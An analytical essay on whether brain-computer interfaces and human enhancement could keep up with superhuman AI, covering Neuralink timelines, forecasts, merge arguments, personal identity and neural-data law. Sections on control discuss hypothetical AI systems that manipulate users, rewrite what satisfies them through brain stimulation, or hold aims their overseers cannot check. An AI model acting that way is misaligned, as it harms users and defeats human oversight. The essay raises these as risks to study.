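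These forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors. Their dates have also changed a lot. The group's April 2025 scenario put superintelligence in 2027, but by that December its model pointed to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

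The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
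| thezvi | Replaces the best human AI researchers | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beats 90th-percentile professionals | 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beats 90th-percentile professionals | 50% by 2047, if it happens this century |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events. Both groups gave an 80 percent chance that the milestone would come before 2100, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. These dates are probably too late, because the panel answered before METR's estimate of the speedup and because the question was when most panelists would agree that such AI exists, which could be some time after it does.

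### From patients to healthy users

A brain implant has to pass several tests before healthy people can expect to benefit from it, and most of these tests take years no matter how good the engineering is.

The first is a pivotal trial. Neuralink's trial, LINK, will measure how well people control a device, how independent they are in daily life and how safe the implant is over the long term (Dent, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). The company has not announced how many people will take part or when the trial will end, Silverman reports. Follow-up runs for 24 months after surgery (AiSeek, *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial*, 2026).

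The company must then apply to sell the device. FDA rules allow 180 days for the review, but it usually takes longer because the agency asks for more information. Earlier implants in the nervous system took seven to ten years from their first human tests to US approval.

| Implant | First human tests | US approval | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multichannel cochlear implant | 1978 | 1985 | 7 |
| Deep brain stimulation for tremor | 1987 | 1997 | 10 |
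| NeuroPace's implant for epilepsy | 2004 | 2013 | 9 |

Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024 and told investors that it expected approval by 2029, according to Reuters' *Neuralink Plans 20,000 Surgical Implants per Year*. Five years from first implant to approval would be quick by these standards but not absurd. A single serious safety problem could delay approval. Florian Solzbacher, a co-founder of the implant maker Blackrock Neurotech, told The Debrief that regulators can put a company on hold after one, as the FDA once did with a large maker of pacemakers.

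Healthy people would reasonably want stronger evidence of safety than patients do, and that takes large numbers. If n people receive an implant and none of them suffers a particular complication, the highest risk p that still fits the result reasonably well satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If none of 30 people is seriously harmed, the true risk of serious harm could still be almost 10 percent. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people with no serious harm. Neuralink plans to perform 2,000 operations a year from 2029, so it could reach 3,000 people in 2030. If everything goes to plan, five years of follow-up would then last until 2035.

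A healthy person might not have to wait that long. Once the FDA approves a device for patients, American doctors can legally use it for other purposes, so an enthusiast might find a willing surgeon. But the device would let them control a cursor, which they can already do about as well with a mouse. To sell an implant as an enhancement, a company would have to show that it helps healthy people, and the FDA can block a trial if the risks outweigh the likely benefits to participants and the value of the knowledge gained. This test is the hardest to put a date on, because there is no design to run a trial on.

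Surgeons would also need to implant devices in many people. In its investor plan, Neuralink aims to perform 20,000 operations a year by 2031 at five large clinics, bringing in $1 billion a year, or about $50,000 per operation. At that rate, reaching a million people would take 50 years. Cochlear implants took almost four decades after their first US approval to reach a million people, even though their benefits were clear and the surgery doesn't enter the brain.

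### Neuralink's promises and results

Musk's timelines for Neuralink have usually been too short. According to a report carried by Virgin Radio Dubai, he predicted at least four times from 2019 onward that human trials would begin, but the company applied to the FDA only in early 2022. The agency rejected the application, partly over concerns about the implant's lithium battery. The table also draws on Fortune (2022), Fortune (2025), Teslarati, Clubic and Fox News.

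| Date | Promise or forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | First human implant in about six months | About 14 months |
| July 2024 | "High single digits" of patients by the end of 2024 | Three by January 2025 |
| July 2024 | Probably more than 1,000 people with implants in 2026 | More than 30 by November 25, 2026 |
| January 2025 | 20 to 30 more implants in 2025 | About 18 more by late January 2026 |
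| March 2025 | First Blindsight implant in a person by the end of 2025 | None by November 2026 |
| December 2025 | High-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026 | At least nine more participants from January to November |

The goal for 2025 was nearly right, but the forecast of 1,000 implants was off by a factor of about 30. Musk's longer-term forecasts look even less realistic. In August 2024 he suggested that millions of people might have Neuralink implants within ten years, Teslarati reported. The company's plan for investors is 20,000 implants a year from 2031, which would leave it far short of millions in 2034. Quartz's *Elon Musk's Neuralink predicts 20,000 brain-chip implants a year by 2031* treats even this plan with caution because of Musk's record.

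Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, said in September 2025 that a healthy person would receive the company's implant in about three or four years, according to dev.ua's *Elon Musk's Neuralink plans to convert thoughts into text*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* also gives 2030 as the goal. Neuralink could well meet this target, since it needs only one volunteer and permission to operate. Meeting it would give little indication of when an implant could make that volunteer more intelligent.

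According to Fortune, Musk told Neuralink's staff in a 2022 meeting that he feared advances in AI would outpace the company and make its work worthless.

### China's faster start

China has moved faster than the United States on approvals. Its regulator registered an implant called NEO on March 13, 2026, and a surgeon at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai performed the first commercial operation on July 13, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026), from China Economic Net. Researchers first implanted NEO in a person in October 2023, less than two and a half years before its approval.

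Part of the reason is that NEO does less. The coin-sized device sits outside the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, so it doesn't touch brain tissue. It detects when a person tries to grasp something and closes an air-powered glove around their hand, according to People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*. The Greek news site Liberal.gr, citing Bloomberg, reports that the developer tested it in 36 patients and that the approval covers only people with spinal cord injuries who can still partly move their upper arms. NEO has fewer channels than implants such as Neuralink's.

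More ambitious devices are being developed. In July 2026, the Shanghai company NeuroXess said that its flexible implant, which goes under the dura, had entered a fast-track review (Qi, 2026, *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*). The regulator had published principles for classifying BCIs a month earlier. China's latest five-year plan names BCIs as one of six strategic industries of the future, and officials have promised simpler reviews and guidelines for reimbursement.

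Some Chinese researchers also want to enhance healthy people. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, worked with King's College London to review several hundred Chinese papers and patents on non-medical BCIs. It concluded that China embraces cognitive enhancement as a goal for BCIs, has realistic ways to achieve it, and does research about as sophisticated as that of the United States and Britain. Foreign collaborators contributed to a small and shrinking share of the work.

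The study is good evidence of intent, but papers and patents can't show that enhancement works. Much of the research it found concerns signal processing, new materials and ways of detecting mental and emotional states. A headband that detects when a worker is tired could be useful to an employer without making the worker smarter. China has shown that a determined government can take years off the approval of a simple device, but China still has to solve the same scientific problems as everyone else.

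### What could close the gap?

AI could speed up work on interfaces. It already makes decoders more accurate and helps them run longer between calibrations. *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (Chu, 2026) credits advances in AI with helping move BCIs toward clinical use. Better models might also design electrodes, find safer proteins or work out what signals to send to the brain.

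But much of the time needed to develop an implant is spent observing how it affects people. Suppose a new implant would take ten years, with four spent on design and analysis and six on surgery and follow-up. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the project would still take 6.4 years. A very advanced AI might predict long-term harm well enough for regulators to accept shorter trials, but by then superhuman AI might already have arrived, ahead of the implant.

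Devices that don't need surgery could spread much faster, since a company can sell millions of headsets without training surgeons. The devices on sale today record too little brain activity to do much more than a keyboard or microphone can. Merge Labs hopes to get a better signal with ultrasound, but expects the work to take many years. AI glasses could reach many people sooner, but people use them through their eyes and ears, and better AI makes them more useful without any change to the brain.

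Deliberately slowing AI would be a more direct way to gain time. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause and governments to follow with an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, thezvi reports.

A pause of a few months would do almost nothing for augmentation. If superhuman AI would otherwise arrive in 2028, developers would have to delay it by seven years to reach 2035, by which time Neuralink might have good long-term safety data on an implant for patients. An implant that improved thinking would presumably take longer. The pause would also have to let researchers keep using existing AI for neuroscience, or it would slow augmentation as well as AI.

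### McConaghy's plan to compete with AI

Trent McConaghy, an entrepreneur who works on AI and blockchains, has the most explicit plan for winning this race, which he calls "bci/acc," short for brain-computer interface accelerationism. In an early 2024 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*, he estimated that artificial superintelligence was three to ten years away and compared people's future position to that of ants today. He also argued that slowing AI down would fail because a single country or company that kept going could dominate the rest.

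The plan, set out in McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, relies on consumer demand and goes roughly like this:

1. Companies sell people headphones that track focus, glasses that show subtitles, and devices for typing without surgery.
2. New uses make these devices popular. People send silent messages, search recordings of everything they have seen, and hold conversations in pictures that AI generates.
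3. Buyers want better performance, partly to keep up with patients who have implants. They turn to surgery or to optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light by adding genes to them. Western governments allow this because of the danger from AI, or smaller countries allow it first.
4. The connection becomes at least 100 times faster, and each person gains a silicon "co-brain" with at least 100 times the storage and computing power of their own brain.
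5. The silicon part outgrows the biological part and eventually replaces it.

The plan has an advantage over a global pause, because nobody has to agree to it. A company can take the first step for profit, and many have. The second step also looks achievable. By 2018, MIT researchers could pick up silently spoken words with a headset, and camera glasses can record what their wearer sees.

The plan's third step is a problem because better glasses and headsets give their owners less reason to pay for brain surgery. Envy of people with implants would increase demand only if implants gave them an obvious advantage, and today's best users perform about as well as a healthy person using a mouse. A small country might well approve implants early, but approval would not itself give users that advantage.

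The fourth step assumes that the connection is what holds people back. If people can express deliberate choices at only about ten bits per second, a link with 100 times the capacity would be mostly idle. Competing AI systems could use the same chips and programs as the co-brain, so the hybrid could outperform them only if its human part added something they lacked.

McConaghy's dates are also a problem. Three to ten years from 2024 is 2027 to 2034, but even under its investor plan, Neuralink would be treating only 20,000 people a year by 2031. McConaghy's own plan would benefit greatly from the slowdown he considers unworkable.

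### Would smarter people bring AI sooner?

Bostrom expected enhanced people to bring about machine superintelligence sooner, but also to manage its arrival better. In his 2014 article for The Conversation, he added that even enhanced people could not keep up with machines, because the physical limits of machine computation are far beyond those of any biological brain.

Whether this is right depends on what the enhanced people work on. Suppose that building superintelligence needs 10 more years of research at today's pace, and learning to control it needs 15. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, superintelligence takes five years and learning to control it takes seven and a half, so superintelligence still comes first. But if enhancement makes safety research three times faster and other AI research only one and a half times faster, safety takes five years and superintelligence takes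 about six years and eight months. Bostrom's hope makes sense if greater intelligence also makes people more careful, or if enough of the enhanced people choose to work on safety, though a company that owned the technology might want them to work on something else.

The argument is weaker now than it was in 2014. AI does a growing share of AI research, so if superhuman AI still hadn't been built by the 2030s, a few thousand smarter people might not change its arrival date much.

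Genetic enhancement would be slower still. Parents using in vitro fertilization can already choose among embryos, but in 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated that picking the one with the highest genetic score for IQ out of ten would add only about 2.5 points on average, using the genetic data then available. Editing many genes at once might raise IQ far more, if researchers could do it safely. Either way, the children have to grow up, and a child conceived today would finish college around 2050, the expert panel's median date for AI that outperforms most professionals.

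### What each order of arrival would take

Superhuman AI comes first if AI progress continues at close to its present rate. It probably comes first even if progress slows to the pace the expert panel expects, because augmentation needs a scientific discovery and a decade or more of trials. If neural recording kept growing at its past rate, a million-channel implant would arrive in the 2070s or later, and no one has shown that such an implant would make a person superhumanly intelligent.

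Augmentation could come first if AI stalled below the level of the best human experts, or if governments held it there for well over ten years. In that time, someone would also have to find a signal that enormously improves a healthy brain's reasoning, prove that it is safe, and get it into enough people to matter. A war or an economic collapse that stopped AI development would probably stop much of this research too.

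Augmentation would keep pace with AI only if each improvement in AI made the people connected to it more capable than the same AI working alone. This is possible as long as people have knowledge or judgment that the AI lacks. Chess players had that advantage over their engines for some years and then mostly lost it. An implant would restore the advantage only if it improved the player's own thinking.

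Superhuman AI might also build the interface, as Kurzweil seems to expect. He has predicted that AI will match people in 2029 and that brains will start connecting to the cloud in the 2030s. In his 2024 book, superhuman AI helps to build the interfaces. An AI that could understand the brain in enough detail might solve problems that neuroscientists have failed to solve for decades. People would then be relying on a superintelligence to enhance them, so they would need to have it under control, or at least aligned with their interests, beforehand.

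## Would merging with AI keep people in control and leave them themselves?

Merging with AI would not by itself keep people in control. A faster connection can carry more instructions, but it doesn't ensure that an AI will follow them, and people can't meaningfully approve decisions they can't check. Whether a heavily augmented person would still be the same person depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers have never settled. A more ordinary danger is losing a device one relies on, which has already happened to patients because a company ran out of money.

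### The case for merging

At Neuralink's public launch in July 2019, Elon Musk said that AI would leave people behind even if it was benign. VICE's *Elon Musk Announces Plan to Merge Human Brains With AI* quotes him as saying that with a high-bandwidth interface, "we can go along for the ride." Euronews (2019) reported that the goal was to secure "humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI."

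Musk also argues that a faster link would help with alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims people want it to. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) reports a September 2026 interview in which he said people communicate at about 100 bits per second at most, while computers exchange trillions. He said any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines.

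In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman argued that if two species both want to be the dominant one on the planet, they will clash, so it would be better to have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else." He wrote, "I think a merge is probably our best-case scenario." In his view, people might merge with AI by plugging electrodes into their brains, or just by becoming close friends with a chatbot.

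Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI will become much more intelligent than people.
2. A close enough connection will turn a person and an AI into a single system.
3. The human part will direct the machine part.
4. The machine part will share the person's aims.
5. So people who merge will keep control of their future.

Musk and Altman argue at length that AI will overtake people and that people should join it, but they say much less about why the person would be in charge or why the AI would share the person's aims. Connecting a person to an AI doesn't guarantee either, however fast the connection is.

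A brain-computer interface would connect its user to a model that a company had trained, with whatever aims the training had produced. Neuralink's DJ Seo hopes users will be able to talk to an AI model at the speed of thought and hear its replies through earphones, according to Current Affairs' *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*. This would speed up communication without changing how trustworthy the model is.

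AI systems that nobody had merged with would still exist. If one had dangerous aims, merged people would have to compete with it, and they would have a slow human part that it lacked. Merged people could also fight one another, as unmerged people do.

### Who would direct whom?

Musk suggested on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that people might stay in charge by serving as AI's "source of will," and he used the brain as a model. In his account, the limbic system (older structures involved in emotions and drives) is much less intelligent than the cortex, yet much of the cortex's effort goes into satisfying it. He said computers already form a third layer that serves the other two, and a benign AI might do the same.

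The comparison with the cortex and the limbic system shows that a smarter system can serve a simpler one, but not that an AI will serve its user. The cortex and the limbic system develop together in one body, and neither can survive without the other. An AI doesn't depend on any particular user in this way.

A smart layer can also satisfy a drive while defeating its purpose. Musk's example is sex, which people mostly have without trying to reproduce. An AI whose only aim was to please the limbic system might find a similar shortcut, especially if it could write to the brain. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. In a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, some rats starved because they kept pressing the lever instead of eating.

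Proponents' own descriptions of merging don't always put the person in charge. Muskwiki, a collection of Musk's statements, quotes him as saying in 2019 that "the vast majority of our intelligence will be digital." In 2017, Altman thought the merge had already begun, citing as evidence that phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He said he had a very hard time resisting what the algorithms wanted him to do.

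People might not notice a loss of control. In the 1960s, the neuroscientist José Delgado stimulated a site deep in a patient's brain, and the patient turned and looked around. When Delgado asked why, the patient gave ordinary reasons, such as looking for slippers. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and often explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Someone with an implant might sincerely take credit for a decision the machine had made.

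A person who is formally in charge of an AI may still end up approving actions they can't check. Suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions a day on someone's behalf, and the person needs five minutes to check one. In a little over eight hours, they can check 100. If they choose those at random, they have a 1 percent chance of checking a given harmful action. They could read the AI's summaries instead, but they would then rely on the AI to report its own mistakes. A faster brain-computer link would save little time if the person spends most of the five minutes thinking.

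### Kitamura's limit on consent

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, puts a similar idea into a formal model. Let Φ be the brain's capacity to process information, and let F be the amount of information that has to pass between the brain and the machine while the person decides whether to consent to something. The amount of processing that can go into genuine consent is then:

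C = g(Φ, F), where F ≤ Φ

The function g rises with both quantities. Since F can't exceed Φ, C can't exceed g(Φ, Φ). A more powerful computer makes the combined system more capable, but it doesn't increase how much the person can genuinely agree to.

Kitamura also assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially. If so, a person with an interface could at some point keep up with AI only by letting the machine decide things the person had not really consented to. Kitamura proposes adding lab-grown brain organoids, which would count as part of the brain and so raise the limit, but assumes that larger organoids pose a greater risk to the user's identity. The paper therefore recommends combining a small organoid with a machine.

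The model isn't based on data, and its conclusion follows almost directly from one assumption, that any processing which decides whether consent is valid must happen in the user's brain. Someone who thinks a machine can become part of the mind would reject that assumption. It's also unclear why an organoid's activity should count as the user's consent if a chip's doesn't, since tissue grown in a dish wouldn't automatically share the user's values.

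People also consent to many things they can't follow in detail. A patient can agree to heart surgery without understanding every step, because they know what the operation is for, what the main risks are and how the surgeon's earlier patients did. Similarly, a person could set an AI's goals and limits and leave the rest to it. But patients can rely on surgeons partly because other surgeons, hospitals and courts can judge the work. This kind of consent would be much less safe with an AI whose aims were in doubt and whose work nobody else could check.

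### Could closer contact teach AI what people want?

Musk's best reply is that the connection could improve the AI's aims. He told Lex Fridman that it is hard to know how to make a plant happy because a plant communicates so little. He argued that AI would have a better idea of what people want if they could communicate thousands or even millions of times faster. He presented this as a possible help with AI safety, not as a panacea.

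Brain signals can carry useful feedback that a person hasn't put into words. In 2017, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues at MIT and Boston University had people watch a robot sort objects into two bins while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. When people see a mistake, their brains tend to produce a characteristic signal within about half a second. When the system detected this signal, it made the robot switch to the other bin. Detection was far from perfect, but the person didn't have to press a button or say anything.

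This could give people a faster way to object, which would help when an AI is acting quickly. But the signal appears only if the person recognizes the mistake. Anyone can see that a can of paint is in the wrong bin, but a person who can't tell that a proof or a drug design is flawed will produce no signal.

Faster signals may also be a worse guide to what people value. A smoker who is trying to quit may want a cigarette all day, and an AI that learned from those cravings would wrongly conclude that the smoker wants to keep smoking. Musk acknowledged that having to compress thoughts into a few words may help people work out what matters most, and that a higher data rate would probably make people more verbose.

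Knowing what someone wants is also different from trying to bring it about. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes very well. More information from the brain could help an AI that is already working to serve its user, but it could help a manipulative one just as much. An interface that writes to the brain adds another risk, because an AI rewarded when its user is satisfied could change what satisfies them.

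### Making people smarter first

Some people who fear superhuman AI also want augmentation, but for a different reason. They hope to create people intelligent enough to solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, argues that nobody alive today can work out how to build a general AI that leads to a good future. Benson-Tilsen thinks there are some decades left to do this, and that it will probably require solving philosophical problems too hard for the current population to solve in that time.

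Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They want an international ban on developing superhuman AI and suggest using the time to increase human intelligence. They think humanity would get only one chance to align a superintelligence, because a failed attempt would kill everyone. Researchers would therefore have to recognize a flawed plan before trying it.

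This approach avoids the hardest part of merging, which is having to trust an AI's aims. The smarter person would start with an ordinary human brain and grow up among other people. Benson-Tilsen prefers this to brain emulation partly because an emulated mind could end up with distorted values. Brain regions beneath the cortex are especially important to a person's values, and their varied structure makes them harder to model accurately.

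Benson-Tilsen favors germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome has many variants associated with high IQ, and dismisses brain-computer interfaces in one word, "weaksauce." Editing genes in adult brains might add two or three standard deviations at best, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adulthood and many cells would not receive the edits.

Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates how much a baby's genome could raise its IQ. Existing genetic scores explain at least 12 percent of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is at least √0.12, a little over one third. A genome 10 standard deviations above average on the score should therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. This extrapolates far beyond anyone in the data used to build the scores. The gain would still be less than half of the seven standard deviations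 Benson-Tilsen is aiming for, so the plan also needs better scores, stronger selection or parents well above average.

Time is a bigger problem, because the children have to grow up first. The plan makes sense only if governments stop superhuman AI for decades or if such AI proves much harder to build than most forecasters expect. Benson-Tilsen argues that a delay is useful only if people have a way out when it ends, and sees intelligence amplification as the only one.

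The plan also has a milder version of the control problem. Ordinary people would struggle to check the work of someone seven standard deviations above average, just as they would an AI's. They would have better reasons to trust a human than an AI, but very intelligent people have served terrible causes. Benson-Tilsen also points out that the children could not consent to any of this.

### Would it still be you?

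A person could stay in control and still lose their identity, which matters more. The philosopher Susan Schneider describes someone who adds a microchip to improve working memory, another years later to connect to the internet, and then further enhancements. In *The Future of the Mind*, she asks at what point that person would stop being themselves. According to Futurism, she warned in the Financial Times that Musk's plan could amount to "suicide for the human mind."

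*Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, gives two ways this could happen. If microchips can't support consciousness, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would leave something that behaves like the person but experiences nothing. Even if microchips can, enough changes might leave a conscious being who is someone else.

Many advocates of merging accept what Schneider calls patternism, the view that a person is a certain pattern of information processing. A brain replaces most of its molecules over time, and patternists hold that the person survives because the pattern does. On their view, a computer with the right pattern could be the same person.

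Schneider objects with a story from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a fatal brain condition and pays a company to scan his mind into an android. When the scan ends, he is still lying in the scanner with the same condition. The android has his pattern too, but they can't both be Jake. A patternist could add that a person has to follow a continuous path through space and time, which would make the man in the scanner the real Jake. But then a scan could never save anyone's life and would only create a replacement.

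This objection works well against copying, but an implant leaves the original brain in place. Replacing that brain gradually is the harder case.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines tiny devices that each learn to do exactly what one neuron does and then take its place. He considers what could happen to consciousness during the process:

- It might vanish suddenly, but then the replacement of a single neuron, or even a part of one, would have to switch off a whole mind.
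- It might fade gradually, but then people would lose much of their experience while behaving normally and believing that nothing had changed.
- It might remain throughout, which Chalmers finds by far the most plausible.

Even if the result had the same kind of mind, it could be a different person, just as an identical twin is. Chalmers imagines replacing 1 percent of a man's brain each month for 100 months. If the man survives each month's change, he survives them all. Chalmers leans toward accepting this argument and considers gradual replacement the safest form of uploading, but he finds personal identity very puzzling and would hesitate to let anyone scan and destroy his brain.

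Arguments made of small steps can go wrong. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing all of them does. More importantly, Chalmers's devices do exactly what the old neurons did, while an enhancement is supposed to change how a person thinks. Even a sound version of his argument would therefore not show that someone could survive a long series of enhancements.

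Derek Parfit offered a way to think about such a series in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in survival is the psychological connections between a person now and a person later, such as memories, intentions and character traits, and that the number of these connections can vary. He called two stages of a life strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct connections as most people keep from one day to the next.

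Suppose each upgrade preserves 90 percent of whatever remains of the original connections. After n upgrades, the share left is:

0.9ⁿ

Six upgrades leave 53 percent and seven leave 48 percent, so the seventh takes the person below Parfit's threshold. But nothing dramatic happens at that point, and on this view perhaps no single upgrade ends a life. Ordinary lives change in a similar way. A woman of 80 may share few memories or aims with the girl she was at eight.

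| View | Many large enhancements | Gradual replacement with exact duplicates | Scanning and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is a living brain | Survives if the brain remains intact | Dies | Dies |
| A person is a pattern | Survives if the pattern does | Survives | Survives, but so might several copies |
| A person is a pattern with a continuous path | Survives if the pattern does | Survives | Dies |
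| Survival comes in degrees | Partly survives | Keeps nearly everything that matters | Keeps nearly everything that matters |

Parfit's view may comfort people who fear large changes, but it also weakens one of the main reasons to merge. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who want to become posthuman usually want to be there to enjoy it. That wish makes sense only if identity is deeper than a psychological or physical pattern. But the usual arguments that someone could survive uploading or extensive neural implants depend on identity being just such a pattern. People could avoid this conflict by wanting a successor who carries on their projects, but that is a different goal from surviving themselves.

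The same question arises for humanity as a whole. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the good outcome in Altman's essay would mean the extinction of our species. Whether that is a loss depends partly on how much our successors would have in common with us, and on whether anyone had a choice.

### When a device changes the person who has to decide

Existing implants raise some of these problems. In 2004, Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease whose deep brain stimulator let him move but also made him manic. Neither medication nor new settings solved the problem, and without the stimulator he was bedridden. His doctors judged him competent to decide when the stimulator was off, so they switched it off before asking him whether he wanted to keep using it. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

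The doctors could consult the man with the device off, when he could think clearly. This might not be possible with an external cortex. Someone who had come to rely on one for reasoning could be unable to decide with it switched off, but if it stayed on, it would contribute to the decision about whether to keep it.

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. She came to feel that it was part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she and her husband had offered to remortgage their house to keep it. She was still grieving for it years later. The device didn't stimulate her brain or do any thinking for her, so losing an external cortex could presumably be far worse.

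### Depending on the company that runs it

Patients with the Argus II retinal implant had a similar experience on a larger scale. The device gave blind people a crude form of vision by sending images from a camera on a pair of glasses to 60 electrodes on the retina. Its maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went out of business. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that more than 350 people had received one of the company's retinal implants.

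One user, Jeroen Perk, broke the processor he wore on his belt and had to look for a spare outside the company. Another, Ross Doerr, needed an MRI scan to check for a possible brain tumor but couldn't get Second Sight to tell him whether the scan would be safe. Barbara Campbell's implant had failed years earlier while she was changing trains in a New York subway station, and it stayed in her eye.

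Early users of any implant face another version of this problem. *The Merge*, Vance's 2026 profile in LIFE, reports that Noland Arbaugh knew the first Neuralink device would be the worst one the company ever made. Unlike replacing an old phone, replacing an old implant requires another operation.

An implant connected to a knowledge store would depend on the store's operator as well as the device's maker. The operator could raise the price, withdraw a service or change the store's content on a disputed subject. Musk has said he wants a brain interface to stop governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. So far, his own companies make both the Neuralink implant and Grok, the AI that one participant controls with it. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, and *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) treats the deal as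 the point where his prediction that people would merge with AI became a business plan.

Users could protect themselves by choosing a device that works with competing AI models and keeps its basic functions working offline. They would also need to be able to disconnect, which gets harder as they hand over more of their thinking.

### Hacking and private thoughts

Medical implants have had serious security flaws. In 2008, Halperin and colleagues showed that they could use radio equipment to read private data from an implanted heart defibrillator, change its settings and make it deliver a shock. In 2017, the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers that someone nearby could have reprogrammed, though no attacks on patients were known. A similar flaw in an implant that writes to the brain could let an attacker cause sensations or movements, or perhaps influence a person's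 mood.

A device that only reads brain activity can also reveal private information. In 2012, Martinovic and colleagues put cheap EEG headsets on 28 people and showed them images such as bank cards, maps and numbers. The brain often responds differently to something a person recognizes. The researchers used this response to reduce their uncertainty about details such as a person's bank or the first digit of their PIN by roughly 15 to 40 percent compared with guessing. The headsets gave only partial information, but a better device would presumably reveal more.

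Companies already collect neural data through some headbands and headphones that monitor stress or sleep, and they may share it without consent, according to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*. In 2024, the Neurorights Foundation examined the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 appeared to have access to users' neural data with no meaningful limits.

### Who could afford to merge?

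Health insurers may pay Neuralink's planned price of about $50,000 for paralyzed patients, but they would have little reason to pay to enhance healthy people. The Nation (2026), drawing on media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, argues that the digital afterlife some billionaires hope for is not meant for the other 99.9 percent.

Unequal access to implants would matter little if they did no more than today's, which offer a healthy person almost nothing. But if they made people much more productive, early buyers could earn more and use the money for the next upgrade. Musk said in 2019 that merging with AI would be optional, but people competing against augmented workers for jobs might feel they had little choice.

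### Rules for neural data and devices

In November 2025, the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology. The standard followed six years of work, according to Smedley (2025). Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’* (2025) reports that it defines neural data as a category that needs protection and makes more than 100 recommendations. Some address speculative possibilities, such as companies marketing to people in their dreams. The standard also advises against non-medical use of neurotechnology by children, whose brains are still developing, and calls on governments to keep the technology affordable.

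UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology is broader than the rules that are legally binding. It covers devices from design to disposal but isn't binding itself, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

| Rule | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment | In force since 2021 | Protects brain activity and information from it |
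| US medical device law | In force since 2023 | Requires makers of connected devices to plan for security flaws and updates |
| Colorado's privacy law | Covers neural data since 2024 | Treats neural data as sensitive if a company uses it to identify people |
| California's privacy law | Covers neural data since 2025 | Lets consumers limit how companies use it |
| EU AI Act | Ban in force since February 2025 | Prohibits subliminal or deceptive AI techniques that distort behavior and are likely to cause significant harm |
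| UNESCO recommendation | Adopted in November 2025 | Sets non-binding standards for governments, researchers and companies |
| US MIND Act | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 | Would have the Federal Trade Commission study neural data and how to regulate it |

Chile has already enforced its protection of brain data. Guido Girardi, a former senator, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and objected to how the company stored his brain data. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data.

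Most of these rules deal with what companies may learn from the brain. The EU's ban on manipulation comes closest to protecting a person's control over their own decisions, and its explanatory text mentions machine-brain interfaces. But none of the binding rules in the table requires a company to keep an implant working after sales end. People with an Argus II would have gained more from a rule that made Second Sight set aside money for repairs, or hand over its software and spare parts, than from any of the privacy laws.
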